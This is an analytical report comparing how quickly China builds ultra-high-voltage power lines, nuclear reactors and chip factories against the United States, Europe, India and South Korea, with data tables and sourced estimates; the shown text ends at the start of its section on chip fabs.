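Gansu Daily describes the station at Wuwei, in Gansu province, where a new line to Shaoxing in Zhejiang begins. Alternating current from power plants first passes through switchgear, which can cut it off if there is a fault. Transformers then adjust the voltage to suit the converter valves, stacks of electronic switches that turn alternating current into direct current. The station near Shaoxing does the same in reverse.

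Older valves use switches called thyristors. The operator can turn a thyristor on, but it turns off only when the surrounding alternating-current grid brings the current through it to zero. These valves therefore need a strong grid at both ends, usually with large coal or hydropower plants nearby. A voltage dip at the receiving end can interrupt transmission, and a coastal region that depends on many such lines could lose power from several at once.

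The Wuwei–Shaoxing line uses "flexible" direct current, with transistors that the operator can turn off at any moment. This lets its converter stations control voltage and frequency themselves, which helps in a desert with many solar panels. Zhejiang Daily reports that it is the first UHV line with this technology at both ends.

### State Grid's plan and its critics

State Grid began to promote UHV lines at the end of 2004, under its new head, Liu Zhenya. China was short of electricity, and coal trains were clogging the railways. Liu argued that China should burn coal near the mines, dam the rivers of the southwest and send the electricity east over these lines. He also wanted Chinese companies to make the equipment. Golden writes that State Grid put some 2,000 engineers on the program, paid for research by more than 300 professors and 1,000 graduate students, and aimed to buy 90 percent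 of the equipment from domestic suppliers.

Retired engineers and officials fought the plan for years. They objected less to long direct-current lines than to State Grid's proposed backbone of alternating-current lines, which would have joined several regional grids into one synchronized system. They thought the backbone would cost too much and could allow a fault in one region to black out half the country. Some also suspected that State Grid wanted a single grid because it would make the company harder to break up.

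Central government officials shared the worry about blackouts. Dialogue Earth reported that by 2018 analysts thought State Grid had shelved the backbone and was building alternating-current lines only within regions. The national power-system plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps the regional grids separate and links them with direct current. So the critics largely won the argument over the backbone, but State Grid got its long-distance lines.

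The first UHV line, an alternating-current link of about 650 kilometers from Shanxi to Hubei, opened in January 2009. Two direct-current lines followed in mid-2010. China Southern Power Grid built one from Yunnan to Guangdong, and State Grid built the other from the Xiangjiaba dam to Shanghai. Both used equipment from European and Chinese suppliers.

### The slowdown and the revival

In 2014 the government included nine UHV lines in a program to reduce air pollution in eastern cities, and many of them opened in 2016 and 2017. By then China had less need for them. Electricity demand grew by 11.7 percent a year from 2003 to 2012 but by only 0.5 percent in 2015, when provinces were approving far too many coal plants. Dialogue Earth counted one UHV approval in 2016 and two in 2017.

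State Grid planned to have 37 lines by 2020. It had 26 in December 2021, according to the Taipei Times, and China Southern had another four.

Approvals picked up again from late 2018, when the NEA published a list of lines to speed up. The desert solar and wind bases announced in 2021 needed a way to send out their power, and the shortages of 2021 and 2022 made eastern and central provinces more eager to import it. In 2025 State Grid won approval for a record 17 UHV projects, according to its social responsibility report for that year. It started building nine and finished six.

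By those figures, State Grid had at least eight approved projects waiting to start at the end of 2025. These would be the first candidates for construction in a takeoff, though 15 of the 17 approvals were for alternating-current projects, which mostly strengthen regional grids rather than carry power across the country.

### How many lines, and how long

Global Transmission, a trade publication, lists 46 projects at the end of 2025, 22 of them alternating-current and 24 direct-current. State Grid reports 42 because it leaves out China Southern's four direct-current lines. Golden's count of 45 dates from slightly earlier. At least two more projects have opened in 2026.

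Published lengths differ much more. Golden gives more than 40,000 kilometers for direct-current lines alone, up from about 28,000 at the start of 2021. Global Transmission gives over 62,000 kilometers for both types. The 24 direct-current lines add up to about 42,000 kilometers, which leaves about 20,000 for alternating current. The alternating-current routes total only about half that, so the 62,000 figure apparently includes some routes twice, where two circuits share the same towers.

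The United States has about 3,800 kilometers of high-voltage direct-current line, none of it UHV. In 2023 the country added 55 miles of line at 345 kilovolts or more, compared with around 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

### How long the lines took

The table gives the main dates for eight direct-current lines. "First planned" is roughly when the government or State Grid first announced the line, so it leaves out any earlier studies. All the lines run at 800 kilovolts except Changji–Guquan, which runs at 1,100.

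| Line | First planned | Approved | Construction began | In operation | Length (km) | Capacity (GW) | Cost (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangjiaba–Shanghai | 2005 | April 2007 | December 2007 | July 2010 | 1,907 | 6.4 | 23 |
| Hami–Zhengzhou | By 2011 | May 2012 | May 2012 | January 2014 | 2,210 | 8 | 23 |
| Changji–Guquan | By 2013 | December 2015 | January 2016 | September 2019 | 3,293 | 12 | 41 |
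| Yazhong–Jiangxi | 2016 | August 2019 | September 2019 | June 2021 | 1,711 | 8 | 24 |
| Baihetan–Jiangsu | 2018 | November 2020 | December 2020 | July 2022 | 2,087 | 8 | 31 |
| Hami–Chongqing | March 2021 | Mid-2023 | August 2023 | June 2025 | 2,260 | 8 | 29 |
| Wuwei–Shaoxing | 2022 | Mid-2024 | July 2024 | Due early 2027 | 2,370 | 8 | 35 |
| Inner Mongolia–Hebei | 2022 | 2025 | December 2025 | Due 2027 | 700 | 8 | 17 |

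Golden's claim that Chinese UHV lines normally take two years from approval to operation is fairly accurate, though slightly optimistic for recent lines. Four of the six finished lines in the table took between 20 and 23 months. The five direct-current lines that State Grid finished between May 2025 and June 2026 are a fairer test, because they include every such line from that period and so weren't picked for speed. They took 22 to 31 months from groundbreaking, with an average of 26. Approval usually came shortly before groundbreaking, so the time from approval was usually a little longer.

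Lines that use new technology take longer. Xiangjiaba–Shanghai, one of the first two 800-kilovolt lines, took 39 months from approval. Changji–Guquan, still the only 1,100-kilovolt line, first carried power at the end of 2018 but took 45 months to enter full operation. In 2018, Dialogue Earth estimated that UHV projects take three to four years to build, which fits these two lines but not the ordinary ones.

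Wuwei–Shaoxing is also taking more than two years. State Grid broke ground in July 2024, but Zhejiang Daily dates full-scale construction only from 2025, so the groundbreaking may have been largely ceremonial. Xinhua reported that the first electricity reached Zhejiang on 28 November 2026. Engineers still had to complete most of a program of 682 tests, including deliberate faults and a trial at heavy load. According to Gansu Daily, they should finish in mid-January 2027.

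The two-year figure leaves out most of the lead time. The Five-Year Plan of March 2021 listed Hami–Chongqing as a line to study. State Grid broke ground 29 months later, and the line took more than four years from that first mention to operation. Baihetan–Jiangsu took nearly four and Yazhong–Jiangxi almost five. Changji–Guquan took at least six, partly because State Grid first planned to run it to Sichuan and then chose Anhui, much further east.

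Some lines slip from one five-year plan into the next. The alternating-current line from Datong to Tianjin was a major project of the plan for 2021 to 2025, but workers were only starting to string most of its cables in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s new west-to-east power transmission line completes key construction milestone* (2026). Under the power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, officials are to speed up work on lines left over from the previous five years.

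In a takeoff, a line nobody has planned yet would take about four or five years under ordinary procedures. Emergency orders could greatly shorten the time before construction, but probably not the two years or so of construction itself, because crews would still have to put up thousands of towers and factories would have to make the converter equipment.

Shorter lines cost more per kilometer for each gigawatt carried because every line needs two converter stations, and a short line spreads their cost over fewer kilometers. Inner Mongolia–Hebei costs about 3.1 million yuan per gigawatt-kilometer, compared with about 1.0 million for the longer Changji–Guquan line.

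### How fully China uses the lines

An 8 GW line running all year at full power would carry 70 TWh. State Grid plans for several of its new lines to carry 36 TWh a year each, or 51 percent of that maximum. The planners chose that level because much of the power comes from wind and solar farms, which don't run all the time.

The Hami–Chongqing line has carried less power than planned so far. It delivered just over 30 TWh between June 2025 and the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chongqing end of Hami-Chongqing ±800 kV UHV DC power transmission project receives* (2026). That is about 38 percent of its capacity over that period. New lines often carry less power at first because the plants meant to supply them are late. In 2017, for example, one line had to rely on coal because its wind and solar farms weren't ready, according to Dialogue Earth.

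Older lines offer a better test. Four lines had delivered 1,002 TWh to Shandong by August 2025, according to Sxcoal's *Shandong receives 1 TWh of power via four DC lines*, whose headline understates the total by a factor of a thousand. The oldest, a 4 GW line at 660 kilovolts, had delivered 402 TWh since February 2011, or roughly 79 percent of its maximum. The other three are UHV lines with a combined capacity of 28 GW. They had delivered 600 TWh, or roughly half of what they could have carried since they opened.

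The Taipei Times reported complaints in 2021 about the cost and low utilization of China's ultra-high-voltage (UHV) network, and cited an estimate that a national network could take 30 years and $300 billion. State Grid responds that the grid should be built "moderately ahead" of demand. It can also point to Zhejiang, where five UHV projects delivered more than 160 TWh in 2025, over a fifth of the province's electricity.

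Both sides have a point. Average utilization can understate a line's value, because a line that is half empty on average may still be full on the hottest evenings, when power is worth most. Chongqing had severe power shortages in 2022. In the summer of 2026, the new line could supply up to 6 GW, about a fifth of the city's peak demand, and a local parts maker that used to cut production in July and August ran all its production lines, according to Xinhua's *How China's grid powers through peak summer demand* (2026).

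The unused capacity on China's UHV lines would be useful in a takeoff. The country's 24 direct-current UHV lines had a combined capacity of about 190 GW at the end of 2025. If operators could raise the lines' average utilization by ten percentage points, the lines would carry another 19 GW on average, more than two new lines could carry at full power. Operators would need plants or batteries in the west that could keep the lines supplied at night, and grids in the east strong enough to take the power safely.

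### How much of the power is renewable

The early lines carried either hydropower or mostly coal power. In 2016 UHV lines carried 172.5 TWh of renewable electricity, 93 percent of it on five lines used only for hydropower. State Grid's experts wanted renewables to supply 30 percent of the power on lines that mixed them with coal. Dialogue Earth found that one line to Zhejiang reached 29 percent and Hami–Zhengzhou 23 percent, while a line from Inner Mongolia to Shandong carried no renewable power.

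In 2021 the government required new lines between provinces to carry at least 50 percent renewable power. The Wuwei–Shaoxing line should carry about 59 percent, or 21.2 TWh out of 36 TWh. State Grid says the planned renewable share on the Hami–Chongqing line is more than half, and Xinhua reports that over 70 percent of the line's power is clean.

The average renewable share is still well below half because older lines carry a lot of coal power. Solarbe, a solar industry news site, reports that the northwestern grid sent 411 TWh to other regions in 2025, of which 140 TWh, or 34 percent, was renewable, up from about 29 percent the year before.

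China still wastes wind and solar power despite building more lines, because wind and solar farms have grown much faster than the lines. Official figures for 2017 show that 12 percent of wind power and 6 percent of solar was wasted. Estimates for the first half of 2026 are above 20 percent for the two together, although they include losses that official figures omit. The power-system plan allows for some waste, with a national goal of using about 90 percent of potential wind and solar output and a minimum of 85 percent in the regions where this is most difficult.

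### Provinces that didn't want the power

Provinces can't veto a UHV line, but they have delayed some. The 2016 Five-Year Plan called for a line to bring hydropower from Sichuan to Jiangxi. Jiangxi was about to open new coal plants and asked to put off the line until after 2025. Hubei was also reluctant to accept new lines from the northwest.

The Jiangxi line seems to be Yazhong–Jiangxi, which opened in June 2021, at least four years before the province wanted it. Jiangxi's objections may have contributed to the nearly three-year wait before construction, but they didn't stop the line. Beijing can evidently overrule a reluctant province if it cares enough about a project.

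Disputes can continue after a line opens, because the two provinces still have to agree on how much power to trade and at what price. The sending province may want to keep its electricity during a drought or heat wave, while the receiving province may not want solar power at midday, when its own panels produce plenty.

The way buyers pay for transmission makes this worse. If they pay a charge on every kilowatt-hour, imported power can cost more than local power even when the line is half empty. The new plan proposes testing charges based partly or entirely on capacity for some lines. Buyers would then pay much of the cost whether they used the line or not, so they would have more reason to fill it.

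### American, German and Indian lines

The Grain Belt Express would carry 5 GW at 600 kilovolts from Kansas, across four states and into three regional grids. Its lead time was 16 years, mostly because it had to win approval state by state. Missouri refused approval more than once, and an Illinois appeals court overturned that state's approval. In July 2025 the Department of Energy also withdrew a conditional loan guarantee. The head of Clean Line, the project's first developer, complained that no planning process covered even two of the regional grids.

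Clean Line's Plains & Eastern project, a 4 GW line that would have taken wind power from Oklahoma to Tennessee, did worse. After Arkansas refused to recognize the company as a utility, the Department of Energy used a 2005 law for the first time to support the line over the state's objections. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, then declined to buy the electricity, and Clean Line's partnership with the department ended in 2018. In China, Jiangxi was also reluctant to buy power from the line built to supply it, but that line still opened.

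| Line | Capacity | Lead time | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hami–Chongqing | 8 GW | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Yazhong–Jiangxi | 8 GW | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Grain Belt Express, first phase | 5 GW for the full line | 16 years | 3 years (planned) |
| SuedLink, Germany | 4 GW | At least 10 years | 5 years (planned) |

China constructs the lines perhaps two or three times as fast, though SuedLink's builders have the harder job of burying their cables. The difference in lead time is much larger. The table probably exaggerates it somewhat, because the Chinese lead times start when a line first appeared in a national plan, while the American one starts when the developer began the project. But even if each Chinese line had needed another two years of earlier studies, its lead time would still be less than half of SuedLink's and less than a third of the Grain Belt Express's.

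India has built a comparable line under a democratic government. The 800-kilovolt line from Raigarh, in the center of the country, to Pugalur in the south runs about 1,800 kilometers and can carry 6 GW. The state-owned grid company ordered its converter stations around the beginning of 2017, and the line reached full capacity in late 2021. That took about twice as long as a typical Chinese line, but far less time than the Grain Belt Express has taken. Unlike the United States, India has a national grid company with the authority to plan a line across several states.

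Texas has some of the same advantages, because a single operator runs most of the state's grid. It has approved the first part of a plan worth nearly $33 billion that includes 2,468 miles of new 765-kilovolt lines. A U.S. takeoff might therefore depend heavily on power lines within one state.

### Grid spending from 2026 to 2030

State Grid plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan over the five years, an average of up to 800 billion a year. It invested more than 310 billion in the first half of 2026, 12.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's State Grid H1 fixed-asset investment tops 310 bln yuan* (2026). That is less than half the annual average, but the company usually spends more in the second half of the year, and its annual budget will probably grow later in the plan.

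Most of the 4 trillion yuan will be spent on things other than UHV lines. State Grid spent 260 billion yuan in 2025 on the distribution networks that serve towns and villages. Ten new direct-current UHV lines at 30 billion yuan each would cost 300 billion, less than 8 percent of the total. Money is therefore unlikely to limit the number of UHV lines in a takeoff.

To meet its 2030 target for west-to-east capacity, China has to add at least 80 GW, the equivalent of ten standard lines, to the 340 GW it had in 2025. Lines that opened in 2026 or were already under construction provide about 42 GW of that, and upgrades to existing lines could add more. State Grid and China Southern would have to start most of the remaining lines by late 2027 to finish them in time. They can easily build two standard lines a year, since State Grid alone finished four direct-current lines in 2025.

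The plan also expands the links between neighboring grids. Many will be "back-to-back" stations, which put both converters on one site with no long line between them. Provinces could then send each other up to 120 GW in an emergency, up from 80 GW in 2025. If a cluster of new data centers suddenly raised one province's demand, its neighbors could send power sooner than a new line from the desert could.

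### Who makes the equipment

Chinese manufacturers make nearly everything a standard UHV line needs. For the Wuwei–Shaoxing line, they developed converter valves that carry 5,000 amperes, 67 percent more than earlier flexible valves, and transformers 80 percent larger than those on ordinary UHV lines, according to Economic Daily. The Chinese manufacturer Pinggao supplied all the high-voltage switchgear for the Wuwei station. *武威±800千伏换流站顺利完成安装调试* (李 and 孟, 2026) reports that the station passed a 72-hour trial in October 2026.

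A few parts have been harder to replace. One is the tap changer, which adjusts a transformer's voltage while the power stays on. State Grid has installed a Chinese-made one for the largest converter transformers on the line from eastern Gansu to Shandong, and says it will last 1.5 million mechanical operations. But the company describes this as a demonstration, so China may still be importing others. Golden adds that only two companies can supply the thyristors for 1,100-kilovolt valves, and that China still imports some high-performance power semiconductors. An embargo during a takeoff would probably hurt the most advanced lines more than the standard 800-kilovolt ones.

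The United States depends much more on foreign suppliers. Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy can build complete converter stations, but Golden expects that American developers would wait years for the equipment even if they already had all their permits. Large transformers also have backlogs of several years. If a takeoff made every country order at once, China could have its factories supply Chinese projects first, while American power lines and data centers would have to compete for the same transformers.

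## Comparisons with other countries for roads, railways and reactors

A few power lines are too small a sample to show that China builds faster in general, and state regulators and courts account for much of the Grain Belt Express's delay. Researchers have much larger samples for roads and railways. The comparison for reactors is close to an experiment, because companies have built the same two designs in China and in Western democracies.

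National totals are a poor guide to how fast a country builds each reactor. China added about 27 GW of nuclear capacity in the decade to May 2026. At a hearing that June, the American congressman Brett Guthrie pointed out that the United States once added 80 GW in 14 years, according to Nuclear News' *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). That is about twice China's annual rate, but American utilities were building dozens of reactors at once, and many took ten years or more.

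Comparisons between even similar projects can mislead. A highway across farmland is a smaller job than a railway tunnel under a city, builders who have just finished five reactors have trained crews and working suppliers, and low wages let a company run night shifts at a price no American builder could match. The date chosen as the start can matter more than any of these differences. Reactor builders normally count from "first concrete", when crews start pouring the base of the reactor building, but by then excavation and ordering have usually gone on for more than a year.

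### Ninety-five Chinese roads and railways

*Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) compares 95 Chinese projects (74 roads and 21 railways) from 1984 to 2008 with projects in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. The Chinese records came from World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan files.

| | China | Rich democracies |
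|---|---|---|
| Projects with schedule data | 95 | 195 |
| Average time | 4.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Median time | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Average schedule overrun | 5.9% | 42.7% |
| Median schedule overrun | 0% | 23% |
| Share finishing late | About 50% | About 70% |

China had no such advantage on cost. Three-quarters of its projects went over budget, and the average project cost 30.6 percent more than planned, after inflation. Ansar and colleagues found no significant difference between these overruns and those of 806 projects in the democracies.

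Most of China's speed advantage came from avoiding delays. Dividing each average time by its average overrun gives planned times of roughly 4.1 years in China and 4.8 in the democracies. On that rough estimate, planned schedules account for less than a third of the 2.6-year gap, and delays account for the rest.

Ansar and colleagues think it more likely that officials and contractors were rewarded for speed, and let cost, quality, safety and public consultation suffer, than that Chinese planners were simply less optimistic about schedules. Less optimistic planners should have set more accurate budgets too. The evidence for the rewards explanation is mostly qualitative, such as heavy-handed resettlement, so it is plausible, but they did not measure it.

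The researchers measured each project from the date its main lenders approved it to the date it was fully in service. This leaves out earlier preparation, so the 4.3 years cover construction and perhaps the very end of lead time. The researchers couldn't adjust for a project's size or starting year. Railways take longer than roads and make up a larger share of the democracies' sample, including 40 of the 45 American projects. Giving China the same mix would raise its average only to about 4.5 years. Differences in size and setting, such as those between a rural highway and an urban railway, could matter more.

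The two banks also choose and supervise the projects they fund. Ansar and colleagues expect these projects to perform better than the average Chinese project, which would make China's record look better than it is. But the banks' purchasing rules could equally have slowed the work down.

The sample leaves out high-speed rail, the best-known example of fast construction in China. China built the 1,318-kilometer line from Beijing to Shanghai in just over three years and opened it in 2011. Japan built the world's first high-speed line, 515 kilometers from Tokyo to Osaka, in about five and a half years, finishing in 1964 at nearly twice the budgeted cost. Japan was a democracy working with new technology, so democracies don't always build railways slowly.

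### The financial crisis that hasn't come

Ansar and colleagues focused more on waste than on speed. They could compare costs with benefits for 65 Chinese projects, using traffic as the main measure of benefit, and costs were higher in 55 percent of them. The expressway from Yuanjiang to Mohei, in Yunnan, cost 24 percent more than planned. It attracted about half the forecast traffic and charged about half the planned toll, so it earned only a quarter of the expected revenue.

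From their results, they estimated that cost overruns added $8.9 trillion to China's liabilities between 2000 and 2014. That looks too high even on their own assumptions. They multiplied the country's total capital investment, $29.1 trillion, by 30.6 percent, but that spending already includes the overruns, so the result should be about $6.8 trillion. The method also assumes that factories and apartment blocks went over budget by as much as roads built with World Bank loans.

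"Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility? Evidence from China" (2016) predicted that China was heading for a national financial and economic crisis unless it moved to fewer and better projects. Ten years later, no such crisis has happened, though the debt problem the paper described got worse, especially for local governments. State-owned banks kept extending loans, the economy kept growing, and the sharpest shock came from housing developers. The prediction had no date, so it could still come true, but expecting Chinese construction to stop soon because of it would have been wrong for the past decade.

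### The AP1000 in China and Georgia

The AP1000 is a 1.1 GW reactor that the American company Westinghouse designed for quick assembly from large factory-made modules. Chinese state-owned companies built four, at Sanmen and Haiyang on the east coast, and American utilities built two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The dates come from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the U.S. Department of Energy.

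| Reactor | First concrete | Commercial operation | Years | Years planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Haiyang 1 | September 2009 | October 2018 | 9.1 | 5 |
| Sanmen 2 | December 2009 | November 2018 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Haiyang 2 | June 2010 | January 2019 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.4 | 4 |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | April 2024 | 10.4 | 4 |

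China's four reactors took nine years on average to build, only slightly less than Vogtle's, which took more than ten. Spangler and colleagues attribute 13 to 16 months of Vogtle's delay to Westinghouse's 2017 bankruptcy and the Covid-19 pandemic, which would account for most of the difference.

Builders in both countries started before engineers had finished the detailed design. In China, manufacturers had to redesign the pumps that circulate cooling water, and safety requirements changed after the Fukushima accident. In Georgia, the owners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for more than 180 amendments to their license. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two more AP1000s in 2017 after spending over $9 billion. Average building times don't include those two reactors.

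The costs were much further apart. Sanmen's two reactors cost about 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion), 54 percent over the original estimate. Vogtle's two cost about $35 billion, two and a half times the estimate. The American reactors also had more protection against aircraft crashes than the Chinese ones.

Wages explain part of the gap. Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* puts a nuclear construction worker's annual pay at roughly $80,000 in the United States and $12,000 in China. Vogtle had more than 9,000 workers on site at its peak. Even if it had kept that many for ten years, paying them Chinese wages would have saved only about $6 billion. This estimate leaves out wages at the factories that supplied the plant, but most of the difference remains unexplained.

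### The EPR in China, Finland and France

The EPR is a larger French design of about 1.6 GW. China built two at Taishan in Guangdong, Finland built one at Olkiluoto and France built one at Flamanville. The Taishan costs are from Liu's talk at Harvard, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*.

| Reactor | First concrete | Connected to the grid | Years | Planned cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
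| Taishan 1 | November 2009 | June 2018 | 8.6 | 50 billion yuan for both | 85 billion yuan for both |
| Taishan 2 | April 2010 | June 2019 | 9.2 | | |
| Olkiluoto 3 | August 2005 | March 2022 | 16.6 | About €3 billion | About €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3 | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17.0 | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion, before interest |

China built its Taishan reactors in about half the time France took to build one of the same design, and paid less than half as much per gigawatt. But work at Taishan started two to four years after work at the European sites, where builders had already run into many of the design's early problems. China also had more than 20 other reactors under construction at the time. Before these projects, Finland hadn't started a reactor since the 1970s, and France hadn't since 1991.

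### Later Chinese reactors

China has built much faster since those first units. It started building a CAP1400, an enlarged AP1000, at Shidao Bay in June 2019 and connected it to the grid 5.3 years later. Zhangzhou 2, a reactor of Chinese design, took about 5.2 years, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Chinese reactors that opened between 2012 and 2021 took six years on average, compared with about nine worldwide, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). The world average includes China, so the gap between China and the rest of the world is larger.

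China is also building more AP1000 reactors, in a local version called the CAP1000. The owners expect the new units to take about 4.7 years to build. Crews needed an average of 1,249 days to install the reactor vessel at the original four reactors, but 547 at the new ones. Spangler and colleagues calculate an average time saving of 48 percent across the stages that the new units had reached by mid-2025.

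None of the CAP1000s in the data had reached the later stages, where the original reactors lost a great deal of time. The original reactors took about 1,640 days to get the top on the containment building, and as long again to start commercial operation. The CAP1000s have cut that first stage to about 800 days. They will take less than four and a half years in total if they cut the second stage by as much, and 6.7 years if they don't shorten it at all.

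American builders could also get faster. In the more cautious of two scenarios, Spangler and colleagues project that the next two-unit AP1000 plant in the United States would take seven years, the one after that six, and the fourth five and a half. They call these numbers preliminary, and achieving them would require the country to keep ordering the same reactor.

China had 37 reactors under construction in September 2026, totaling about 42 GW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. That is roughly half the world's total. Only 11 countries were building reactors at the start of the year, five fewer than two years earlier, according to Mycle Schneider Consulting's *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (2025). If the Chinese reactors run for as many hours as existing ones, they will generate about 328 TWh a year, nearly as much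 as the 315 GW of solar China installed in 2025 will.

Reactors ordered during a takeoff would start up too late to supply power in its first years. Even China's existing goal of about 110 GW in operation by 2030 looks hard to meet. China had 64 GW in September, and finishing every reactor now under construction would bring it to about 106 GW. The rest would have to come from reactors that start construction almost immediately and finish in record time.

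### Licensing and the wait before first concrete

Chinese builders often start work on a reactor soon after they get permission. Breakthrough Institute found that 19 of 30 reactors under construction in China had reached first concrete within a couple of weeks of their construction permit or State Council approval, whichever came later. In the US, Vogtle's owners got their license in February 2012 and poured first concrete 13 months later.

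The Chinese figure reflects readiness to build rather than quick licensing. The NDRC approved the Lufeng plant in Guangdong in September 2014, but the State Council authorized construction of the first two units only in August 2024. Crews poured first concrete six months later. The lead time of more than ten years was about twice the expected construction time. An experimental gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay took 18 years from proposal to operation.

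Much of the preparation takes place during this wait. Nye writes in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* that coastal provinces secure land quotas, water rights and permission to relocate residents well before national approval. The State Council then approves reactors in batches. It approved 46 between 2019 and 2024, and ten on a single day in April 2025. It has never cancelled a reactor after final approval, though its halt on inland plants has stopped projects earlier in the process. Suppliers can therefore treat an approved reactor as almost certain business, which isn't true in the United States.

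### Costs and learning by repetition

In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compared construction costs before interest. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly level since. Liu and colleagues later noted that French auditors put France's recent construction cost at over $10 per watt, compared with $4 on their own original chart. In the Harvard talk, Liu put China's current range at $1.80 to $2.50 per watt.

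The Chinese figures come from company and news reports, yearbooks and environmental assessments, because nobody publishes audited costs. Liu also had to assume a 3.5 percent interest rate to remove financing costs. The resulting errors are unlikely to hide a fourfold gap, but they could easily hide a modest rise or fall within China.

Liu found surprisingly little evidence that repetition explains the low costs. Experienced construction firms finished the reactor buildings faster, but firms with more experience of installing equipment took longer, probably because the equipment had become more complicated. The second reactor at a site took no less time than the first.

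That seems to contradict the large savings on the CAP1000, but the greatest benefit probably comes from solving a new design's problems. In Liu's data, the first reactors of each new model also took unusually long. Once a design works, building it a tenth time may bring only small gains.

Liu gives more weight to domestic suppliers. Plants that bought a larger share of their equipment and services in China cost less per watt, and some Chinese-made parts cost half as much as imports. This is a correlation, and the domestic share rose as China gained experience. Domestic supply and experience probably depend on each other, because a manufacturer will invest in making reactor vessels only if it expects many orders.

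Chinese companies have also built reactors of their own design in Pakistan, near Karachi. Those reactors took just under six years each, close to the Chinese average, but cost about twice as much per watt as in China.

### How much the political system explains

Authoritarian government doesn't seem to be the main cause of fast construction, because China's first AP1000 reactors were slow to build and democracies have built quickly in the past.

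South Korea offers the cleanest test because it moved from military rule to elected government while it was building reactors. Hanbit 1, begun in 1981 under military rule, and Hanbit 5, begun in 1997 under an elected government, each took about five years to build. Through both periods, South Korea kept ordering reactors and moved more of the manufacturing to domestic companies. In 2017, a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power took office, and the World Nuclear Association links the weaker political support to delays in the building program.

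France connected more than 40 reactors to the grid in the 1980s. EDF, the state-owned utility, ordered them in long series from a single main manufacturer. France was still a democracy and EDF was still its utility when it spent 17 years building Flamanville 3. Before that, France had not started building a reactor for 16 years, and it then chose a new, more complicated design.

However, the French government launched its program in 1974 without a vote in parliament, and opponents had few ways to stop it. The program also shows that speed and low cost don't always go together. According to Liu, costs stayed stable while EDF repeated a design but rose each time it moved to a new model.

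A state-owned builder and steady orders don't guarantee speed. India has both, but its Rajasthan 7 reactor took 163 months to build, more than two and a half times as long as China's Zhangzhou 2.

Cheap finance helps in a different way. If a company spends evenly over *T* years and borrows everything at an annual interest rate *r*, interest raises the cost of the plant by this factor:

total cost ÷ construction cost = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

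| Interest rate | Interest added over 5 years | Interest added over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 9% | 20% |
| 9% | 26% | 62% |

China National Nuclear Corporation pays 3 to 4 percent interest on its debt, according to the Breakthrough Institute. Low rates make companies more willing to order reactors and to keep going when a project is late, though they don't make crews work faster. Sanmen's owners kept building through years of delay, while the South Carolina utilities abandoned their project.

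Steady orders for a settled design, with suppliers and crews already in place, explain construction times better than the political system does. China's system matters more before construction, when the government can reserve sites, limit opposition and promise decades of orders. Democracies have kept up similar programs for 10 or 20 years, but an election or a fall in demand can end them, and rebuilding the workforce would take longer than the early years of a takeoff.

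### Safety and quality

No Chinese power reactor has had a serious accident, but this is weak evidence of safety because the country's reactors have run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total. Worldwide, severe accidents have occurred at three nuclear power plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years.

The best-known problem was at Taishan in 2021, when damaged fuel rods leaked radioactive gas into the first reactor's cooling water. EDF, which owns 30 percent of the plant, said it would have shut the reactor down if it had been in France. The Chinese operator shut it down about a week later, and it stayed off for a year. EDF blamed worn parts in the fuel assemblies, so the episode raises more doubts about how the plant was operating than about how fast China built it.

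Nye cites a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency that praised China's safety regulator but found it short of staff. China's nuclear capacity has nearly doubled since then. Working conditions are another concern. The Breakthrough Institute describes long hours and frequent night shifts, and reports that 900 workers at the Tianwan plant stayed through the Chinese New Year holiday to finish a reactor dome on schedule.

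Slow construction doesn't guarantee quality. At Flamanville in France, inspectors found too much carbon in the steel of the reactor vessel's lid and faulty welds in the steam pipes. South Korean suppliers forged safety certificates for cables, and in 2013 the authorities shut down reactors to replace the cables. In both countries the public learned of the defects, and the repairs caused long delays. Outsiders would be less likely to hear about similar faults in China, so a lack of reported defects there is weaker evidence of quality.

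The clearest case against haste comes from the railways. In July 2011, weeks after the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, two high-speed trains collided on another line near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Government investigators blamed badly designed signaling equipment that officials had approved without proper checks. After the crash, the government lowered train speeds and suspended approvals of new railways while it inspected the network.

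## Chip factory construction times and their limits

A chip factory, or fab, can open on schedule and still need a year or more before most of its chips work, whereas a reactor runs at full power soon after it passes its start-up tests. China builds fabs about as fast as anyone, but it has had much more trouble making AI chips in them.

### From an empty site to working chips

A fab makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimeters across, and engineers measure its capacity in wafers per month. The industry association SEMI divides construction into three phases. Crews first put up and enclose the building. They then install power, pipes and air systems and build the cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Finally they install the manufacturing tools and connect them to power, water, gases and drains.

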